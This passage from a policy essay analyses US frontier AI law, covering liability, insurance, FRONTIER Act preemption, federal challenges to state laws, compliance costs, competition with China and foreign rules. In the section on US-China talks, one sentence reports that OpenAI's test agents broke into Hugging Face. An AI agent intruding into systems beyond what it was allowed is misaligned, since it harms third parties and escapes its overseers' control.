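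Even under strict liability, a victim must prove what caused the harm. If a terrorist had used three companies' models and a chemistry textbook, a court might never establish which of them the attack had depended on. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes how responsibility can also spread across the companies that supplied the data, trained the model, built the agent and switched it on. Good records would help, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve a model's weights and activity data after certain incidents. This could provide evidence for victims as well as investigators.

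Some harms would also cost more than any company could pay. In the earlier example, a catastrophe that killed 10,000 people counted as a $130 billion loss. A safeguard that made it 0.1 percentage points less likely would be worth $130 million to the public. A developer with assets of $60 billion could lose no more than that, so the same safeguard would be worth only $60 million to it. To a start-up with $2 billion, it would be worth $2 million. Liability therefore gives the weakest incentive to the company with the least to lose, which may also be the one taking risks to catch up.

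Damages also come too late for people who have died. The threat of damages can still prevent harm, but only if decision-makers expect to be at the company when it has to pay. An executive who hopes to win the market this year may not worry much about a verdict in 2032.

### What insurance could add

Insurance could make developers pay part of that cost earlier, because premiums are due before anything goes wrong. If insurers charged careless developers more, safeguards would save developers money every year. Insurers would also have their own money at stake, unlike verifiers paid by their clients.

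Keith reported a proposal for compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. That law requires the owner of a large reactor to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at the other reactors, which may be part of why the nuclear industry's inspection scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's.

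The Price-Anderson model would be harder to apply to AI. Five developers sharing a $130 billion loss equally would owe $26 billion each. Price-Anderson also limits what the industry has to pay, so victims of a larger disaster would depend on Congress. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to use in setting premiums. If they based premiums on a company's size instead of its safeguards, insurance would compensate victims without making anyone more careful. It would be more realistic to start with smaller, more frequent losses, such as hacking by agents, and let insurers learn from those claims.

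Mutual inspection could also conflict with competition law. Hawley opposes giving AI companies an antitrust exemption because he does not want them "colluding". Congress could reduce that danger by letting a public body or an insurer do the inspections, so that rivals would not have to share plans.

### Large companies and silence

One objection to penalties is that they favour large companies. A fine of $1 million is trivial for a company that takes in $178 million a day, but it is more than a day's revenue for Alder, the invented start-up, which takes in $300 million a year, or about $820,000 a day. The state laws mostly avoid this by reserving their main penalties for large developers. The FRONTIER Act would let the government fine Alder too. Its amounts are maximums, so a court could set a lower fine, but Alder's investors would have to plan for the worst case. Fines set as a percentage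 of revenue would be fairer and would deter large companies better. Even the European rule is not fully proportional, because its €15 million alternative would be about 5% of yearly revenue for a company that earned €300 million.

Critics also argue that liability slows everyone down. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that Hawley's bills would "set American AI and the economy back". Such rules are meant to cause some delay, which is justified where it prevents more harm than it causes. The objection is stronger against a law as broad as the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over ordinary software that poses no catastrophic risk.

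The most serious objection to penalties is that they discourage companies from reporting faults, since a report may give evidence to a regulator or to people who want to sue. Haykel describes the opposite approach, giving companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for audits and openness. According to PYMNTS, a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would grant immunity for AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use, if the developer published a model card and key design specifications. Immunity might produce more disclosure, but it would leave victims to pay for harm caused by faults the developer had disclosed.

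Congress could encourage developers to report more violations without preventing victims from seeking damages. American aviation regulators waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an accidental violation through a confidential system, but not for crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could waive the fine if a developer reports a violation within days and then fixes it, and impose a much larger fine if the developer hides it. Victims could still sue over any harm and use the company's records as evidence, but not the report itself.

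## State, federal and foreign law, and the argument about falling behind

American states wrote the country's first frontier AI laws, but under the Constitution a valid federal statute takes priority over state law, and Congress can decide how much state law to displace. It could set a standard that states cannot add to, or a minimum that they can exceed. If Congress passes nothing, the state laws continue to apply.

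### The ceiling in the FRONTIER Act

Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), as introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies.

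The word "new" makes it unclear whether the clause would block existing laws. Section 9 says that no state may "adopt or enforce" such obligations, which suggests that it would. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. But a state could argue that a duty from 2025 is not new, and a court would have to decide.

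The ceiling would also cover more companies than the federal duties that replace state law. Those duties apply only to frontier developers, while section 9 protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, its developer would have no duties under the act, and no state could require the developer to disclose its tests or report incidents.

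However, section 9 does not list whistleblower protection, so California could probably keep its rules on that. It also does not list bans on releasing a model. A state could not require an outside body to certify a model before release, but it might be able to ban the release outright, unless a court found that the ban conflicted with the rest of the act. It would be odd for Congress to allow a ban while forbidding a certification requirement, which is milder.

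Timing is a more serious problem. If the bill became law in March 2027 and displaced existing state laws, California would immediately lose the power to make large developers follow their safety frameworks, but the federal duty to publish and follow one would not begin until March 2028. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the market for private verifiers will take years to set up, while the limits on state law start immediately and never expire. Congress could solve this by delaying the limits on each subject until the matching federal duty takes effect.

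Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have displaced a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is therefore narrower but permanent. LawAI, the think tank where Charlie Bullock works, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

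### A floor, or state law alone

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline of her revised bill that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption". The bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have also proposed a floor, in an outline of a SAFE AI Act that Lau and colleagues list among November's developments. Neither outline is yet a bill. Senator Warner uses the name SAFE AI Act for a different proposal, on testing AI models.

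Suppose Illinois strengthened its law to require two audits a year, by an auditor that the state chose. For Birch, the invented very large developer, the three designs would have these results:

| Design | The Illinois rule | Birch's position |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling (FRONTIER Act as introduced) | Illinois could not enforce it | One compliance audit a year, by an auditor Birch chooses, plus a licensed verifier once one is available |
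| Federal floor (Trahan's revision; the Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline) | Stands if it counts as more protective | Must satisfy both the federal rule and the Illinois rule |
| State law alone | Stands unless a court strikes it down | Must satisfy Illinois, with no federal audit duty |

The floor depends on who decides what "more protective" means. If Illinois's two yearly audits checked only whether Birch followed its framework, while the single federal audit also tested its safeguards, each rule would be stricter in one respect. Congress could avoid the problem by comparing individual duties instead of whole laws. Birch would then need a second audit each year to satisfy Illinois and a test of its safeguards to satisfy the federal government, and one well-planned audit could count towards both.

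A state law can benefit people in other states, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. An audit that Illinois requires, for example, would also help people in Texas. But a state cannot easily obtain classified information about weapons or hacking, and a few state officials would be supervising some of the richest companies in the world.

### The executive branch against state laws

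President Trump has tried to restrict state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

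Her memo gave three grounds for suing over a state law: it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations override it, or it is otherwise illegal (CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). The second ground looks weak against the frontier laws, because there is no federal frontier statute for them to conflict with. The commerce argument is not much stronger. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from farms in other states. Like that law, SB 53 does not favour Californian companies.

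The task force can sue, but it cannot cancel a state law by itself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force with airline deregulation, in which Congress itself barred states from controlling fares and routes. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW that the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws without action by Congress (*Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*).

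The main test was Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI output that could lead to unfair decisions about people (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Polis had doubts about the original law from the start, so the lawsuits may not have decided the outcome. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override statutes like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power.

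The White House can influence state AI laws without going to court, as it did in Utah. Doug Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. California, New York and Illinois, which have Democratic governors, have kept their AI safety laws.

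In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws, which the order could not do. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports the framework's central claim, that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers, control over where companies build data centers, and rules for their own use of AI. Lennett notes that the framework also opposes any new federal body with power to regulate AI broadly. If Congress followed the framework closely, the state frontier laws would no longer apply, and no regulator would take over their role.

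### What the rules cost

Critics of binding rules have a serious case. Compliance costs money, each state might impose different duties, and technology changes faster than legislatures can update the law. If the rules cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones, the United States could end up with less influence over the most powerful systems without being any safer.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, gives the largest cost figure. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers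 state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it is little help in estimating what three frontier laws cost a few developers.

Better evidence for the critics comes from European privacy law. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded in 2022 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had driven out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. The measured effect was large and fell on small developers as well as large ones. This is a good argument against applying frontier duties to every start-up, but none of the state frontier laws does that.

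No comparable measurement seems to exist for SB 53. As a rough example, suppose a developer needs 30 extra staff at $400,000 each and spends $8 million on outside audits. The total of $20 million would be a real burden for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, at 4% of that revenue, but it would be only 0.03% for a company with $65 billion.

Safeguards can cost far more than reports about them. OpenAI's monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as what it monitors. A law requiring such monitoring would be much more expensive than SB 53, and critics would have a stronger case against it.

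### Conflicting and ageing rules

Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave an example of a true conflict at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect or keep to do so. He argued that such problems burden small businesses most and may lead some services to leave difficult states.

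The frontier laws differ but don't conflict in this way. For example, their reporting deadlines differ, but a company that meets the shortest one everywhere complies with all three. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in simple rules, acknowledges in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the three states have aligned on the core elements, and it asks other states to follow them. It also warns of "chaos at the state level". That could still happen if many more states act and each wants its own auditors, which would be a good reason for Congress to make one audit report valid everywhere.

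OpenAI's federal blueprint would build on the same laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes its plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress writes recent and pending state laws into a national framework. A developer that already complies with California's law would have little new to do under this framework, which may partly explain OpenAI's interest. The framework would also bind any competitor that has so far avoided those states' rules.

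Rules about AI go out of date quickly. The compute threshold is one example, and a test that Congress writes into a statute could be useless within a year. Federal preemption makes this worse if Congress fails to update its own law. Fiefia criticized even the three-year version on these grounds, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." This is a reason to give an expert regulator the power to revise technical rules, and to let states act when that regulator doesn't.

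### The argument about China

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, warned that the United States could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, as quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Trump made a stronger version of this argument when he signed the December order, predicting only one winner. If he is right, even a small delay could be decisive.

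American developers have a lead. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in late September 2026. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which put it ahead of the other leading Chinese models with published weights. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and American or Chinese developers might have better models in-house.

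A law's effect on a seven-month lead depends on what the law delays. Writing a transparency report or reporting an incident need not delay a release. A compulsory 60-day review would delay each American release by two months, reducing the lead to about five months. The lead would not shrink further with each release, as long as developers kept working on the next model during the review.

A law that slowed research itself could eliminate the American lead over China. If American developers worked at three-quarters of their present speed while Chinese developers kept theirs, a seven-month lead would disappear after 28 months. It would probably take longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Even so, competition with China is a strong argument against a long pause that binds only one country, but a weak one against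 the disclosure and reporting duties that states have enacted.

Some safety rules would help preserve the American lead over China. Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, and suggests that Congress could require the companies to fix their security before training more powerful models. His suspicion doesn't prove theft, but if he is right, China could close much of the gap without doing any research. A rule that held up a model for two months to protect its weights would then be well worth the delay.

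Chip exports probably matter more than reports or reviews. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced American chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped by then. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. A government worried about losing its lead would have more reason to examine those export licences than California's incident forms.

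### What a shared rule saves each company

The main reply to the cost argument is that a shared rule removes the disadvantage of being the only cautious company, as in the two-company example. It would also remove Anthropic's reason for giving up its pledge to pause, to the extent that the rule covered its competitors.

If Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, an American developer that delays its best model for a month loses customers mainly to other American developers. A federal law would bind those rivals too, so it would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of a short delay, even if China passed no similar law.

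The exception is customers who care more about price than having the best model. Chinese developers publish the weights of many strong models, and a business can run them without paying an American company. Applying the same rules to all American developers would not protect them from that competition, but a fixed cost of $20 million a year would hardly change the prices of a company that earns billions.

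### Rules in Europe, Asia and the UK

American companies would not escape regulation if the state laws disappeared, because other governments also regulate AI.

| Jurisdiction | Position in 2026 | What it means for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act in force; rules for sensitive uses postponed until December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risks have applied since August 2025 |
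| China | Several binding rules in force | Public services with the power to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register; no general law on catastrophic risk |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act in force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines | Developers of models above 10^26 operations must assess and manage risks |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI bill | The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers |

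The EU postponed duties on AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The first group of these duties was due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, delayed that group to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had explained that the technical standards that companies needed were late, and it also presented the changes as a way to make European business more competitive. The amendments did not postpone the duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, and they added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

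China regulates its AI companies more heavily than people in the American debate often imply. Developers must label AI-generated content, and new rules on chatbots that imitate people took effect in July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some customised agents because of the chatbot rules. Many of China's rules serve censorship and political control, so they are a poor model for a safety law. But China checks AI services before launch and still has companies within months of the frontier.

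South Korea's law most resembles the American frontier laws because it uses almost the same compute threshold. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which would not deter any company able to train such a model. In 2024 the British government promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill to impose them, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

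### Whether governments weaken rules to compete

Governments could face the same dilemma as companies if each fears that investment will go wherever the rules are weakest. The EU's postponement and Trump's objections to his own June order are consistent with this, as is the states' record. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American bills with foreign approaches up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that match industry practice became law.

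However, legislators may have rejected the stricter bills for other reasons, such as lobbying or doubts about whether they would work. Some governments have also chosen stricter rules. Illinois added audits to California's approach when it could have copied the weaker law. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. China has tightened its rules while trying to catch up.

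Market size also matters. A company with headquarters in a lenient state must still follow California's law if it wants customers in California. A small country has less bargaining power because a company could leave without losing much. Competition between governments therefore seems to delay rules and weaken them slightly, but it has not led to their general collapse.

### Talks between the United States and China

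After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue, which it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick and credible explanation through a reporting channel could stop them from retaliating. The channel would be valuable even if the two countries continued to race.

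Agreeing on a common limit would take much more. Each country would need to know that the other was complying, and neither is likely to let foreign inspectors into its best laboratories. They might begin with easier checks, such as counting the advanced chips in large data centers, or share methods for securing model weights and containing test agents. These steps would not slow either country, but a government with some evidence of its rival's behaviour would have less reason to assume the worst.

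### Lobbying and election spending

Both sides of the American debate over state AI laws have spent heavily. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, a December 2025 article, cites a Forbes estimate of a $150 million lobbying fight. Republican leaders had just failed to add a provision overriding these laws to the annual defence bill, five months after the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on them.

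On the industry's side, the political group Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose criticism of the FRONTIER Act appears above, is also a leading participant and receives money from donors who are worried about AI safety, so its objections deserve the same scrutiny as CCIA's estimates.

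The results do not show that money had much effect on the elections. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress. Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator in his June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, four months after the White House opposed his bill. But candidates win for many reasons, and Democrats did well almost everywhere in November. Lobbying may have more effect on details that voters never see, such as the definition of a developer in section 9.

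### Prospects in the new Congress

Even with their new majorities in both houses, Democrats will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and many more Republicans to override a veto by Trump. Overriding a veto of a demanding AI law would be very hard.

Preemption makes a compromise harder. The White House and much of the industry mainly want Congress to bar states from setting stricter rules than federal law. Unions, safety groups and many state officials dislike that part of the FRONTIER Act most. Trahan has changed her bill to let states set stricter rules, which makes it more attractive to Democrats but gives Trump less reason to sign it. Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes. Both sides might accept a temporary bar on stricter state rules that covered only companies already under working federal rules.

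Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property and censorship, but not frontier safety. Congress could combine those topics with a frontier safety bill so that each side got something, but Daniels doubts that Democrats could do this and still convince their voters that the law was strong enough.

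Wiblin, who wants strong regulation, identifies ways to make progress despite the veto. Congress could pass measures that at least 70 senators would support, perhaps including whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It could also attach AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the yearly defence bill. The Senate could reject nominees for AI-related posts, and committees could make company employees testify under oath. Hearings could produce evidence that the public lacks, including the results of unpublished safety tests, though they would not impose new duties on developers.

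Democrats also disagree about which committee should do the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, but Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over him on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a position. A single committee could build expertise and write one coherent bill, but creating it could take months, and the existing committees would have less reason to push their own bills.

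State officials want Congress to act, but many do not want it to take away their powers. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked for a comprehensive federal framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development*, 2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the federal draft. Democrats will hold 30 governorships next year, up from 24, so more states may pass frontier laws before Congress does. Fiefia, who is moving to the Utah Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.
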